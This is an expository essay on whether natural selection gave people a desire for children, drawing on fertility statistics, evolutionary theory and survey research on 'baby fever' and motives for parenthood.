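# The Evolved Desire for Children and the Gap Between Wanted and Achieved Family Size

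## What it would mean for evolution to give people a desire for children

Natural selection shaped human bodies and much of human motivation, but psychologists, biologists and demographers disagree about whether it gave people a wish to have children. Some think it did, which seems to follow because selection works through reproduction. Others think it gave people only desires that used to result in children, above all sexual desire and tenderness toward infants, and that the wish for a child who does not yet exist comes mostly from culture and upbringing.

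Rich countries offer the most to argue about. Most adults there can have sex without having children, and on average they have fewer than two. Yet when interviewers ask how many they want, the average answer is about two. If people inherited only a taste for sex and a soft spot for babies, it is unclear why they should want two children once contraception works. If they inherited a strong wish for children, it is odd that they have so few, with more food and safer births than any of their ancestors had. (Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the same facts as a precedent for training that produces aims its designers did not intend.)

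### Births, ideals, desires and intentions

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if one year's birth rates by age held throughout her life. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026) list provisional American rates for 2025 in *Births*: 11.7 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19, then 52.2, 85.6, 96.2, 55.1 and 12.8 for the successive five-year bands up to age 44. Adding the tiny rates before 15 and after 44 brings the total to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each band, so multiplying by five gives 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal arrived at the same figure in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried. The latest final rate, for 2024, was 1.60, according to Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues in *Births*, the official annual report.

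The replacement level, the fertility rate at which a generation replaces itself, is about 2.1 children per woman. Two children replace the two parents, and the extra tenth makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight excess of boys among newborns, which in the United States in 2024 was 1,045 boys for every 1,000 girls. The American rate has been below replacement every year since 2008 and in most years since 1971. South Korea's rate is far lower, at 0.80 in 2025, as The Korea Times (2026) reported from the official statistics. The Star's *Seoul’s fertility rate rebounds for second year* (2026) put the capital's rate at 0.63. Both rates have risen since 2023, when the country's was 0.72 and Seoul's was 0.55.

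KIHASA, a Korean state research institute, notes that the upturn may partly reflect couples catching up on weddings and births they put off during the pandemic. The total fertility rate measures births in a single year, so it can change when people shift the timing of births, even if they have the same number of children. Suppose every woman in a country has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year annually. Each year women postpone some births to later years, so the total fertility rate is 1.8 (two times 0.9). Demographers can correct for this by dividing the rate by one minus the yearly rise in the average age at birth. In the United States the mean age at first birth rose from 27.5 to 27.6 between 2023 and 2024, so delay may explain some of the gap between 1.6 and two.

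Completed cohort fertility avoids the problem. It is the average number of children that women born in a given period have had by the end of their reproductive years. However, the figure for women born in 2000 will not be complete until the 2040s, so the total fertility rate, despite its flaw, is the only measure available for young adults today.

*Unrealized fertility in demography* (Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, 2025) distinguishes between the ideals, desires and intentions that surveys measure. Ideal family size is the number of children a person considers best, either for families in general or for themselves. Some surveys ask only the general version, "What do you think is the ideal number of children for a family?", and the answers probably reflect social norms more than personal hopes. A fertility desire is what a person wants before allowing for obstacles. One large international survey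 programme measures it by asking people to imagine that they could choose exactly how many children to have in their whole life. A fertility intention is what a person plans to do given the obstacles, and surveys ask about it with questions such as "How many (more) children do you intend to have?" Because intentions already reflect some of the obstacles, such as a lack of money or a partner, they are useful for forecasting births but a poor guide to underlying wishes.

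In NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), Sarah Harris of Vermont, who had a daughter at 37 and lost a job four months later, says the cost of raising a child is the reason for having only one, but that "in another era or another life" there might have been more. Harris intends to have one child but may well desire more, which illustrates the difference between intention and desire. Demographers call having fewer children than one wanted "unrealized fertility." A comparison of 13 European countries, cited by Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, found an average shortfall of 0.44 births per woman.

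These numbers don't measure how the wish feels. Researchers have borrowed the everyday phrase "baby fever" for a strong emotional and bodily longing to have a baby, which Finnish studies call "baby longing". A person can want two children, and plan for them calmly, without ever feeling this longing.

### Organisms carry out what they inherited

Selection happens when members of a species differ in some inherited feature and leave more or fewer descendants because of it. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argues that calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that, in past environments, people with the trait outreproduced people without it because of the trait, until the genes behind it became standard in the species. Fitness is success in passing on genes, counted through one's own descendants and those of relatives (inclusive fitness). Symons follows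 the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as the average performance of a design, so one person's number of children proves little about what selection produced.

Selection can only shape responses to things an animal can detect. Symons illustrates this with male attraction to young women. Selection could build a response to visible features, perhaps of skin or face, that went along with age for thousands of generations, but it could not have built a detector of age itself. Animals cannot detect fitness either, so they evolved to want proxies for it, things whose pursuit usually raised fitness in past environments.

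Hunger and the taste for sweetness are the standard example. Hunger moves an animal to eat, and sweetness marks food with quick energy. For ancestors who sometimes went short of food and found sugar mainly in fruit and honey, liking it was an advantage. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, describes taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and now at work in a world of cheap chocolate. Nobody choosing a chocolate bar estimates how it will affect the number of grandchildren they have. As Symons points out, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits the eater today.

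*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that people easily slide from "selection favours fitness" to "organisms pursue fitness", and so confuse a process that runs over generations with a mechanism inside a head. An organism behaves adaptively now only to the extent that present conditions resemble the past ones that shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, later summarised this by calling organisms "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", a line Yudkowsky quotes.

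Tooby and Cosmides quote two researchers who disagreed at the time. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that varied social behaviour might all express one deep rule, for instance "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". The biologist Austin Hughes thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. Low birth rates have been hard for their side to explain. Its best reply is that a few children who are well educated and well provided for eventually leave more descendants. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the search for this long-term advantage and found no evidence for it. Modellers found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which low-fertility family lines outlast high-fertility ones.

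Symons's example of a desire that works against fitness is the desire for tobacco. About half the men and a third of the women among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, smoked when the anthropologist Robert Bailey studied them in the 1980s. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours, and walked back, to earn enough tobacco and cannabis for half a day. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to marry. This did not puzzle Symons, since selection never had the chance to prepare anyone for tobacco. Such cases interested Symons because a new environment separates things that used to occur together, and so can expose the underlying mechanism. By the same reasoning, fast food may reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer cooking does.

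Contraception is a new environment in this sense. When sex regularly led to births, a person who wanted sex and a person who wanted children would have behaved in much the same way and had similar families. With contraception, their behavior and families can differ.

### Fitness is one thing and children are another

The statement that evolution gave people "only proxies" can mean two things, which writers often confuse. One is that evolution gave people no desire for fitness itself. The other is that it gave them no desire for children either, only desires to have sex and to care for infants.

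Evolution almost certainly did not give people a desire for fitness itself, for the reasons Tooby and Cosmides gave and because people in rich countries plainly have fewer descendants than they could. The much stronger claim that it gave them no desire for children does not follow. Children are a proxy for fitness, but so is food, and nobody infers from this that people do not really want food.

Sex leads to pregnancy, pregnancy to a child, a surviving child to grandchildren, and grandchildren to copies of genes in later generations. Selection could in principle have given people a desire for more than one of these steps. A desire for children would still fail to track fitness in many cases. A couple who adopt get the child they wanted but don't pass on their genes by doing so. A man whose donated sperm produces twenty children he doesn't know has high fitness and may feel nothing about it.

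Tooby and Cosmides leave room for an evolved desire for children. They grant that some psychological structures seek goals, by representing a state of the world and adjusting behaviour until that state comes about. A person can imagine having a baby, work toward it and recognise when it has happened, but cannot check whether their genes will be common in a thousand years. People could therefore have inherited a desire for children without inheriting a desire to maximize fitness. Seoul's low birth rate is enough to show that people do not maximize fitness, but it does not settle whether they inherited a wish for a child. It does count against any theory that they inherited a wish for *as many children as possible*, as Dunbar's rule would have it. It is compatible with an inherited wish for only one or two children, or with a wish for children that is somewhat weaker than the wish for a career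 or a house.

### Three accounts of the wish for a child

According to the sex-and-care account, evolution gave people sexual desire and tenderness toward existing infants, but no wish for future children. According to the direct-want account, evolution also gave people a wish to have a child, which may be strong or weak. This wish is distinct from sexual desire, and a person can feel it before any child exists. According to the learned-want account, the wish for children comes mainly from culture, norms and upbringing.

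For the direct-want account to meet Symons's standard for an adaptation, several things must have been true in the past. People must have differed, partly for genetic reasons, in how much they wanted a child. Those with a stronger desire must have left more descendants because of it. Selection must then have built a mechanism specifically for that desire, and the genes for the mechanism must have spread through the species. The claim that the desire itself led to more descendants is the contentious one, because if sex produced children anyway, it is not obvious what a separate desire would have added. Symons notes that consistent selection tends to use up genetic variation, so the desire could be an adaptation even if it is hardly heritable today.

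Colleran's review divides evolutionary explanations of low fertility slightly differently. In one, human psychology evolved to strive for sex and status, not to focus on family size, and efficient contraception has cut the link between sex and births. This is close to the sex-and-care account, with status in place of care. Colleran notes that many evolutionary psychologists take this view, yet almost no theoretical work on falling fertility starts from it. Cultural evolutionists stress that people copy the family sizes of the successful or the majority, which fits the learned-want account well. Behavioural ecologists suppose that people evolved to weigh the costs and benefits of reproduction in whatever environment they meet. This does not clearly match any of the three accounts, because behavioural ecologists have mostly left open which desires guide this weighing. No school in Colleran's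 review corresponds to the direct-want account.

The accounts make different predictions about people who have reliable contraception. On the sex-and-care account, they should keep having sex, stop having children unless something else prompts them to, and love any babies they do have. The direct-want account predicts that many people in very different cultures will give up contraception to have a child, with no sexual motive, though other aims may outweigh a weak desire. On the learned-want account, the number of children people want should follow what those around them value, and could fall close to zero where nobody values parenthood.

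In practice the predictions overlap more than this suggests. When raising children is very burdensome, people with a weak inherited desire for them have about as few as people with no such desire. Norms can strengthen or suppress an inherited desire, so the direct-want and learned-want accounts can both be partly right. The sex-and-care account can also explain planned births without being revised. Someone who has felt tenderness while holding a baby nephew can expect to feel it for a baby of their own, and may decide to have one for that reason.

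## Theory: which desires natural selection should be expected to produce

The main theoretical argument for the sex-and-care account is that selection for a separate desire for children would have been weak. When sex regularly led to births, an inherited desire for sex increased the number of babies people had, and an inherited tendency to feed and protect those babies increased the number who survived. Wanting a child as well would have added few descendants.

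Potts (1997), in *Sex and the Birth-Rate*, argues that people have innate drives for sex and for nurturing children as they arrive, but no biological predisposition for a particular number of them. Sex is frequent and usually infertile, and it helps to bond the parents. In societies without artificial contraception, breastfeeding delays the next conception, so pregnancies come several years apart without anyone planning it. Potts adds that family size falls in every society once people have free access to contraception and safe abortion. This fits the idea that large families came from a lack of choice, but it also fits a weak inherited desire for children.

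Robert Wright's popular book *The Moral Animal* (1994) states the idea in a well-known line, quoted on the economics site Econlib: "We are designed to love sex and then to love the consequences". Wright adds that people need not look forward to loving the consequences. Symons made a similar suggestion in 1979 with a list of the basic motives behind most human social life, which includes sensual pleasure, self-esteem, status, sexual partners and other useful people, but not children. Symons later described the passage as literary and not as a testable hypothesis, so the omission is suggestive at most.

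Tenderness toward infants affected survival, since a newborn whose mother ignored it would soon die. In some mammals, this tenderness depends on hormones that come with motherhood. *Maternal instinct and biology* describes virgin mice that learned to respond to pups' distress calls only after injections of oxytocin, a hormone involved in milk flow and maternal bonding. People depend less on these hormones. Adoptive parents come to love children they never carried, and childless teenagers enjoy holding babies. Because people can feel this tenderness before they become parents, the sex-and-care account can allow for some planned births.

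### Why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that people want things other than descendants, even though only descendants count in evolution, because they are poor judges of how their acts affect their descendants. Mutations can easily make sexual desire stronger or weaker. It is much harder for them to produce a brain that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and how that chance varies with age and health.

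In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. Success might mean living long enough to reproduce, and its probability is *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent sees only a noisy signal of each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. The result depends on this restriction, which represents the idea that evolution cannot equip a brain with the right background knowledge for every situation. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting also brings a pleasure, *b*, whatever happens afterwards. The agent accepts if *b* plus the estimated gain in the chance of success is above zero, and selection favours the value of *b* that leads to success most often.

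If the agent's estimates are right on average in the cases where the two options look equally good, the best value of *b* is zero, and an agent who wants only success does as well as possible. Otherwise, the best *b* is the one that makes the true gain from accepting, *p* − *q*, average zero across the cases where the agent is undecided, that is, where it estimates the gain at minus *b*.

In one of their examples, the chance of success after accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The chance after rejecting is always one third, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise. When the two options look equally good to the agent, accepting is actually better by one sixth on average, and the best size for the pleasure, *b*, is one third. An agent without this pleasure succeeds 50% of the time, an agent with it about 52.5%, and an agent with perfect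 information 55.6%.

Samuelson and Swinkels also cite a 2001 argument by the economist Arthur Robson. Someone who cared only about descendants would have to learn which foods are good from the outcomes of a handful of births, which is too few. A liking for certain nutrients gives much quicker feedback.

Samuelson and Swinkels extend the model to temptation, where a desire can be much stronger when its object is at hand than when a person plans from a distance. They think this was useful because people in the past could judge a hunting trip fairly well but were bad at judging whether they could safely skip a meal in front of them. They suggest that sexual desire may work the same way. If so, conceptions would often have happened against people's own plans, which would support the sex-and-care account.

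The basic model, however, supports that account less than it may seem to. It assumes that the agent wants success itself and that the pleasure of eating adds to that desire. Samuelson and Swinkels even note that an agent who placed no value on success would do worse. The model therefore explains why people want food and sex as well as offspring, but not why they would want food and sex instead of offspring.

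The size of *b* depends on how badly the agent misjudges an act in close cases, as well as on how valuable the act is. People need no special taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. Similarly, if people saw correctly what another child would add to their line of descent, selection would not favour a special liking for having one. If they tended to underrate it, because the pain of birth is vivid and grandchildren are remote, selection would favour such a liking.

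Rayo and Robson (2012, preliminary draft) reach a similar conclusion in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, but they divide knowledge differently. Some facts stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy, while others are local, such as where the prey is today. They model evolution as a designer who knows the lasting facts and chooses a person's tastes, while the person knows the local facts and chooses what to do. Under their assumptions, a desire for offspring almost never leads to the best possible choices unless it is combined with a liking for particular actions.

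The best mixture of the two desires depends on whether the person's local knowledge or the inherited knowledge is more precise. If the local knowledge were perfect, the best design would be to want only offspring, and if the inherited knowledge were perfect, it would be to want only to perform the action. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who fears polar bears more than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. There are few good reasons to approach a bear and many to cross a river, so the hiker's own judgement matters more at the river.

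Whether having a baby in a particular year is a good idea depends on the food supply, whether there is already an infant to nurse, and who is around to help. By this reasoning, selection should have left some room for a person to want a child and to judge when to have one.

### Women who avoided pregnancy and couples who disagreed

Many female primates show when they are fertile, for example by a swelling of the skin. Women do not, and usually cannot tell when they are fertile themselves. The biologist Nancy Burley proposed in 1979 that women lost the ability to tell because those who had it avoided conceiving. She argued that childbirth was painful and dangerous, so once women understood that sex led to it, those who could sense their fertile days could abstain on them. They left fewer descendants than women who could not, and the ability disappeared.

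Burley's hypothesis requires that women knew how conception happens, wanted fewer children than would have maximized their fitness, and could often refuse sex. It is hard to test, and biologists have offered several rival explanations for hidden ovulation, for instance that it kept men close to their partners all month. If Burley's hypothesis is right, women had no inherited wish for children strong enough to outweigh the fear of childbirth. But their conscious wishes must also have affected births enough to change the female body, which is a larger effect than the weak-selection argument implies. Selection could also have responded by strengthening the wish for a child, and the hypothesis doesn't rule out that it did both.

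Bergstrom (2003), in *An Evolutionary View of Family Conflict and Cooperation*, treats children as one of the things people evolved to want. Bergstrom points out that a woman who got pregnant whenever possible would probably not raise the largest number of healthy children. The best gap between births depends on circumstances and is very hard to calculate. Bergstrom therefore expects selection to have given people a desire for children alongside a taste for good food, rest and possessions, which keep a mother strong and help a family get through hard times.

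Bergstrom shows that women's bearing the pregnancies and doing most of the work does not by itself imply that men evolved to want more children than women. If a husband and wife only ever have children with each other, they have the same descendants, and if she dies in childbirth his reproduction ends too. Their interests differ when he may not be the father of all her children. A new baby takes food from her older children and puts her life at risk, and he then has less to lose from both than she does. In that case, selection would favour husbands who want pregnancies more often than their wives do.

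If the number of children a couple has is a compromise between their wishes, men may have evolved to want more children than is best for their own fitness, and women fewer. Bergstrom suggests that birth rates may have fallen as women gained economic power and the compromise moved toward what they wanted. Studies of household spending show that women with higher incomes have more say at home, but Bergstrom offers no evidence that this lowered births. The argument also assumes that wishes about how often to conceive are inherited and have influenced births for many generations. Potts would reject both assumptions.

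### Choosing births before modern contraception

People could limit births long before the pill. They abstained, practised withdrawal, breastfed for years, induced abortions and sometimes killed or abandoned newborns. According to a post on Econlib, sex without reproduction became possible as soon as people worked out where babies come from. The post also cites the sharp rise in American births soon after the government issued condoms to a generation of soldiers in the Second World War. Prosperity and social norms could explain that baby boom without any inherited wish for children, but it shows that people with contraceptives may still choose larger families. In France, births per woman fell through the nineteenth century, when most couples had little to rely on besides withdrawal and abstinence.

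Where people can choose whether to have or raise a child, wanting one can change how many descendants they leave. A couple who want a child may stop abstaining from sex or wean their youngest child sooner, and a parent who wants a child may keep a newborn that another parent would abandon. The desire can affect conception only among people who know that sex leads to birth, and nobody knows when that knowledge became common.

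Contraception could make selection for the desire for children far stronger than it ever was in the past. Suppose that without contraception, women who want children average 6.0 births and other women average 5.8, an advantage of about 3%. If contraception lowers the averages to 2.0 and 1.0, the advantage becomes 100%. Geneticists can look for this stronger selection.

Even a 3% advantage is not negligible, though. If daughters always took after their mothers in this respect, the wish would spread from 1% of women to 99% in about 270 generations, or some 7,000 years. With an advantage of 100%, it would take about 13 generations. With a 3% advantage, if daughters resembled their mothers only a tenth as much, it would take something like 70,000 years, which is still well within the 300,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The argument from weak selection therefore works only if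 the advantage was almost exactly zero, or negative for much of the time.

The example counts births but not whether the children lived, so a desire for children could raise births without raising the number who reach adulthood. Suppose the women who want children have them closer together and half survive, so that 6.0 births produce 3.0 adults. If 52% of the other women's children survive, their 5.8 births produce slightly more than 3.0 adults, and the advantage disappears. But spacing could also favour the desire. If women wanted children more in good years and less in bad ones, more children might survive without any extra births.

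### Feelings that signal a good time for a child

Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, calls signals of this kind "reproductive cues". The term comes from life history theory, the part of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide their effort between growth, survival and reproduction. Rotkirch argues that because pregnancy is so demanding for women, the bodies and minds of young women in particular evolved to be very sensitive to timing. Plentiful food, a committed partner, relatives who can help, and friends who are happy with their own babies are all signals that the time is right, while hunger, stress and loneliness are signals to wait. Rotkirch also counts baby fever as a signal in favour of having a child.

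Selection produced some sensitivity to timing. A woman with very little body fat stops menstruating and cannot conceive while she is short of food. But this mechanism doesn't depend on any desire, and neither does the reduction in fertility from breastfeeding. Timing cues support the direct-want account only if at least some of them act through a feeling.

Rotkirch and two colleagues looked for effects of such cues in population registers, using parents born in Finland between 1960 and 1980. People who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier, as one would expect if deaths in the family signal a short life. Those with more income to lose by becoming parents had their first child later. The two effects were independent. Registers don't record feelings, so the deaths may have worked through an inherited longing, a deliberate decision or a family's expectations. The hypothesis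 is also hard to refute. Rotkirch grants that a pandemic might suppress births through stress, bring them forward because many people are dying, or delay them while people wait for better times. Unless researchers say in advance which effect will be strongest in each group, almost any result will fit the hypothesis.

Caroline Foster's *The limits to low fertility* (2000) falls between the sex-and-care and direct-want accounts. Foster argued that people inherited a disposition to nurture rather than a wish for children as such, but that, unlike other animals, they can notice this disposition and turn it into a conscious wish. She thought this, together with social norms, would lead most women to want at least one child, so birth rates had probably already reached their lowest level. South Korea's birth rate shows that births could fall much further, but it does not show that most women there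 no longer want a child.

Natural selection may also have produced a desire broader than the wish for children. *Explaining below replacement fertility and increasing childlessness*, a paper in *Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes a "legacy drive", a desire to leave something of oneself for the future. For most of history, children were the obvious way to satisfy it. Passing on other things, such as ideas, may satisfy it too, which would explain why some people with a strong drive have no children.

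The economist Bryan Caplan, in the Econlib post that quotes Wright, offers old texts as evidence that people do crave descendants. In Genesis, God promises Abraham offspring as numerous as the stars and the sand on the shore. Ancient writers evidently expected their audience to find this attractive, and Wright's account gives no reason to expect that. But as one reader replied, a warlike society may want many members while its individuals have little desire to raise them. The learned-want account can explain the promise at least as well as the direct-want account.

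Even if people inherit a wish for a child, something else may determine the number they settle on. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, compared the families of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 with a simulation in which everyone had children at the same average rate. White Americans had about twice as many two-child families as in the simulation, and fewer of them had one child or none. Stulp and colleagues attribute this to a norm. An inherited wish might help to explain why so few remained childless, but it is hard to see why selection would have favored two children in particular.

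In *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on the psychology behind decisions to have children and concluded that it was poorly understood. Most studies had only correlated births with social, economic or ecological conditions, so they could not show which conditions were causes. McAllister and colleagues called for more experiments and noted that few existing ones included people outside rich Western countries. The poor understanding of this psychology is a serious gap for the direct-want account. By Symons's standard, its supporters need to describe a mechanism precisely enough to test, but so far they have mostly described the conditions under which people have children.

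## Self-reports: baby fever and the measured wish for a child

To start describing the mechanism, researchers can ask people what they feel when they want a child. Demographers had long asked how many children people wanted or planned. But after their second child was born, Gary Brase, a psychologist at Kansas State University, and Sandra Brase, who worked in its College of Education, looked for psychological research on baby fever and found none. *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* (Brase and Brase, 2012) reports three studies they carried out over nearly ten years.

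Kansas State University's press release *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011) summarises the three explanations of baby fever that the researchers compared. The sociocultural view, a form of the learned-want account, is that women want babies because society teaches them that this is what women do. The by-product view is that a cute baby makes people want to take care of it, and this tenderness leads them to want a baby of their own. The sex-and-care account can explain planned births in the same way. The adaptationist view is that baby fever is an emotional signal from one part of the mind to the others that this could be a good time to have a child. This is a version of the direct-want account in which the wish comes and goes with circumstances, much like Rotkirch's idea of reproductive cues.

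The first study had 80 undergraduate participants. To separate the longing from a level-headed plan to have children, the researchers asked how often people felt a "bodily desire for the feel, sight and smell of an infant" beside them. According to the news site Live Science, women's answers averaged 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 9, and men's averaged 2.69. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 5, so the typical student probably felt the longing only occasionally. A second study brought the number of students to 337. For a third, the researchers recruited 853 adults over the internet, who were older and more varied. Women reported the longing more often than men in these studies too.

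### A longing distinct from sexual desire

Participants also rated how often they felt other desires, such as for money, fame or sex. Women wanted a baby more often than sex, while men wanted sex more often than a baby. If baby fever were just sexual desire in another form, men should have felt it more often than women, since they reported wanting sex more often than women did. However, this comparison between the sexes does not show whether women with stronger sexual desire than other women also long more for babies.

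The result counts against the idea that evolution gave people sexual desire and nothing else that leads to births. It is weaker evidence against the sex-and-care account, which also includes tenderness toward infants. The question about the feel and smell of an infant can't distinguish that tenderness from a desire to have a child, because it doesn't mention having one. An afternoon with a newborn niece might satisfy the desire it describes.

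The second study also tested the sociocultural view. If women learn to want babies as part of a traditional role, those who believe more strongly in traditional gender roles should report more baby fever. These beliefs explained little of the variation in baby fever. This is evidence against learning through traditional gender roles, but women may learn to want children in other ways. A woman who rejects traditional rules about housework and careers may still have grown up assuming that she would have children, as nearly everyone around her did.

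In the internet sample, the longing was usually weaker in older women and in mothers, but stronger in older men. Men and women were about level in their thirties, and men in their forties reported it more often than women of the same age. The women's pattern fits a timing signal, which would be of little use after menopause and might well fade once a woman had as many children as she could raise. But the researchers compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they aged, so the differences may partly reflect the decades in which people grew up.

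### The 24 statements

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups. Positive exposure covers pleasant contact with babies, negative exposure covers crying, tantrums and diapers, and trade-offs covers what a parent gives up in money, career, free time and social life.

Brase and Brase's *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)* (2012) turns these groups into a questionnaire with ten statements on positive exposure, eight on negative exposure and six on trade-offs. Respondents see the statements in random order and rate each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each group's average is a separate score. A typical positive statement is that holding and cuddling someone else's baby makes the respondent want one. The negative statements include wanting to get as far as possible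 from a screaming infant, and the trade-offs include the fear that a baby would destroy one's social life. People who have never had an experience estimate how they would react to it, so a childless student's score is partly a prediction.

Three separate scores are more informative than one. Some people scored high on both positive and negative exposure, and Gary Brase described them as very conflicted about children. A single scale from "loves babies" to "hates babies" would have put them in the middle, with people who had no strong feelings.

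According to Kansas State University, the three factors consistently predicted how much a person wanted a baby. This result is weaker than it sounds because all ten positive statements describe something that makes the respondent want a child, and anyone who already wants one will tend to agree with them.

Gary Brase also said that neither gender roles nor misplaced nurturance received much support as a main cause. His conclusion about misplaced nurturance is hard to accept because the scale includes holding a baby, watching one sleep, smelling baby powder and seeing a relative's newborn, which are the triggers that the by-product view predicts. An evolved timing signal might have the same triggers if friends' and relatives' babies are a sign of good conditions. Asking people what sets off a feeling is also a weaker test than presenting the trigger and measuring the feeling, as experiments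 with images of babies have done. In 2016 Brase used the scale again to relate positive and negative attitudes toward children to people's reproductive intentions.

### Longing in the Finnish surveys

A Finnish survey question comes closer to the direct-want account because it is about wanting a child of one's own, a wish that time with a relative's child would not satisfy. Rotkirch, of Väestöliitto, the Family Federation of Finland, published an article on the survey of 1,560 Finns in the *Journal of Evolutionary Psychology* in 2007. Econlib (2010) gives the question as "Have you felt a strong wish to have your own child?"

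In the Finnish study, more than two-thirds of women in their twenties had felt baby fever, against fewer than half of the men. Women were over three times as likely as men to say they felt it often. Among people in their thirties, 14% of women and 30% of men had never felt it. This need not contradict the American finding that the sexes are about level in their thirties, because the American question was about how often people feel the longing, and the Finnish one was about whether they ever had.

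Caplan noted in the Econlib post that men and women in most countries name almost the same number when asked how many children they want. From this and the Finnish figures, he concluded that women want no more children than men do, but want them more strongly. He also suspected that most men would give up having children for the right price and most women would not. He asked readers whether this was a stretch, and it was, because nobody in the survey had to name a price. But the distinction between how many children people want and how strongly they want them is useful, since a couple who agree on two may still differ in how disappointed they would be with none.

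Väestöliitto's *Family barometer questionnaire 2023* (2024) has a similar question with three answers: never, one to three times in life, or multiple times. People who have felt the longing then say whether they had a child because of it and when they felt it. The listed occasions include adolescence, new love, the arrival of a friend's or relative's child, a miscarriage or abortion, the birth of one's own first child, and a life crisis.

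Rotkirch reports that in every survey year, respondents most often said they first longed for a child while trying to conceive, in no particular situation, or in youth. About one in seven respondents aged 20 to 59 said the longing began when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and a similar share said it began when a friend or relative had a child.

The by-product view predicts that longings will mostly begin near a baby, so one in seven is a low share. Many Finns remember longing for a child without a baby prompting it, which the direct-want account requires, but they may have forgotten a baby that prompted it or not noticed its effect. Rotkirch takes the vague answers as a sign that hormones, personality and bodily cues matter and that people may be unaware of them.

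In *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues (2011) found that about one man in three first felt the longing while already trying to conceive. This is awkward for the direct-want account, because something else must have led these men to start trying, perhaps a partner's wish, a sense that it was time, or a calm preference they had never thought of as longing. The researchers suggest that longing may help men keep trying to conceive and prepare them for fatherhood. Longing could plausibly have evolved to do this, but that is different from making people want a child in the first place.

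Men's longing for a child varied with marital status, plans for children and the number of partners they had lived with or married, but not with education or economic status. Men were less likely than women to say that their longing had led to a child, and it had less influence on their decisions. Rotkirch and colleagues conclude that women's longing affects a couple's births slightly more than men's does, especially for later children.

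### From traits to births

A longing for a child can lead to a birth only through a person's plans and actions, and often a partner's as well. Warren Miller, an American psychiatrist, proposed the most widely used description of these steps in 1994. In his model, traits, which are lasting dispositions to find babies and parenthood attractive or off-putting, lead to desires about whether to have a child, how many to have and when. People then form intentions based on their own desires and their partner's wishes, and these intentions guide behaviour such as stopping contraception.

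Rotkirch and colleagues use this model to interpret baby longing. It helps explain how a man can feel a strong longing that has no effect on births, because his partner's wishes may have more influence on the couple's intentions.

In Miller's terms, the three accounts disagree about whether the desire for a child grows out of inherited tenderness, is itself inherited, or comes from culture. All three predict that tender people will tend to want children, so evidence that they do does not show which account is correct.

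Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025), in *What do we need kids for?*, asked what people hope to gain by having a child. They interviewed 51 Jewish Israelis and combined the answers with statements from earlier scales to make a list of 70 possible reasons. In September 2023, 1,122 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35, none of them parents, rated how important each reason was to them. The researchers had sorted the reasons in advance into 13 motives, and 12 of these fell into four clusters:

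| Cluster | Motives | Average rating relative to the person's own mean |
|---|---|---|
| Life enrichment | personal growth, mastering the challenges of parenting, enjoying the child, nurturance | +0.78 |
| Perpetuity | continuing the family line, contributing to humankind | +0.06 |
| Preservation | strengthening one's people, fulfilling religious obligations | −1.01 |
| Authority | controlling the child, social recognition, yielding to social pressure, ensuring support in the future | −1.13 |

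The thirteenth motive, proving oneself, fell midway between life enrichment and authority, so the researchers left it out of both. Men and women ranked the clusters in the same order, but women gave more weight to life enrichment.

Tartakovsky and Mizrahi were surprised that personal enjoyment came first in a society they describe as conservative and collectivist. Norms may still have a large effect despite the low rating for social pressure, because people who have fully absorbed a norm seldom feel it as pressure. Only about 4% of young Israelis say they want no children, and the state encourages births and pays for fertility treatment.

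The life enrichment and perpetuity scores had a correlation of −0.28, but this could come mostly from how the researchers calculated the scores. They subtracted each person's average from their ratings, so anyone who rated one cluster above their own average had to rate others below it. If four equally variable scores always add up to zero, the correlations between them average −0.33 whatever people feel. The six correlations between these clusters average −0.24. The negative correlation therefore may not mean that people who want a child to enjoy and care for are less interested in continuing the family line.

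Another limitation matters more for the question of evolved desires. Each of the 70 statements gives a reason for having a child, such as "To have somebody to care for" or "To continue the family line", so the questionnaire measures the wish for a child only as a means to something else. Someone who simply wants a child, and would find it odd to have to give a reason, has no statement to choose.

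### Wanting a child and caring for one

Motives that people feel separately should form separate groups in a factor analysis. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, tested this with 15 motives derived from evolutionary theory, including lust, hunger, fear, love, nurture and status. They wrote ten statements for each motive and gave all 150 statements to 510 people in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, sex and region.

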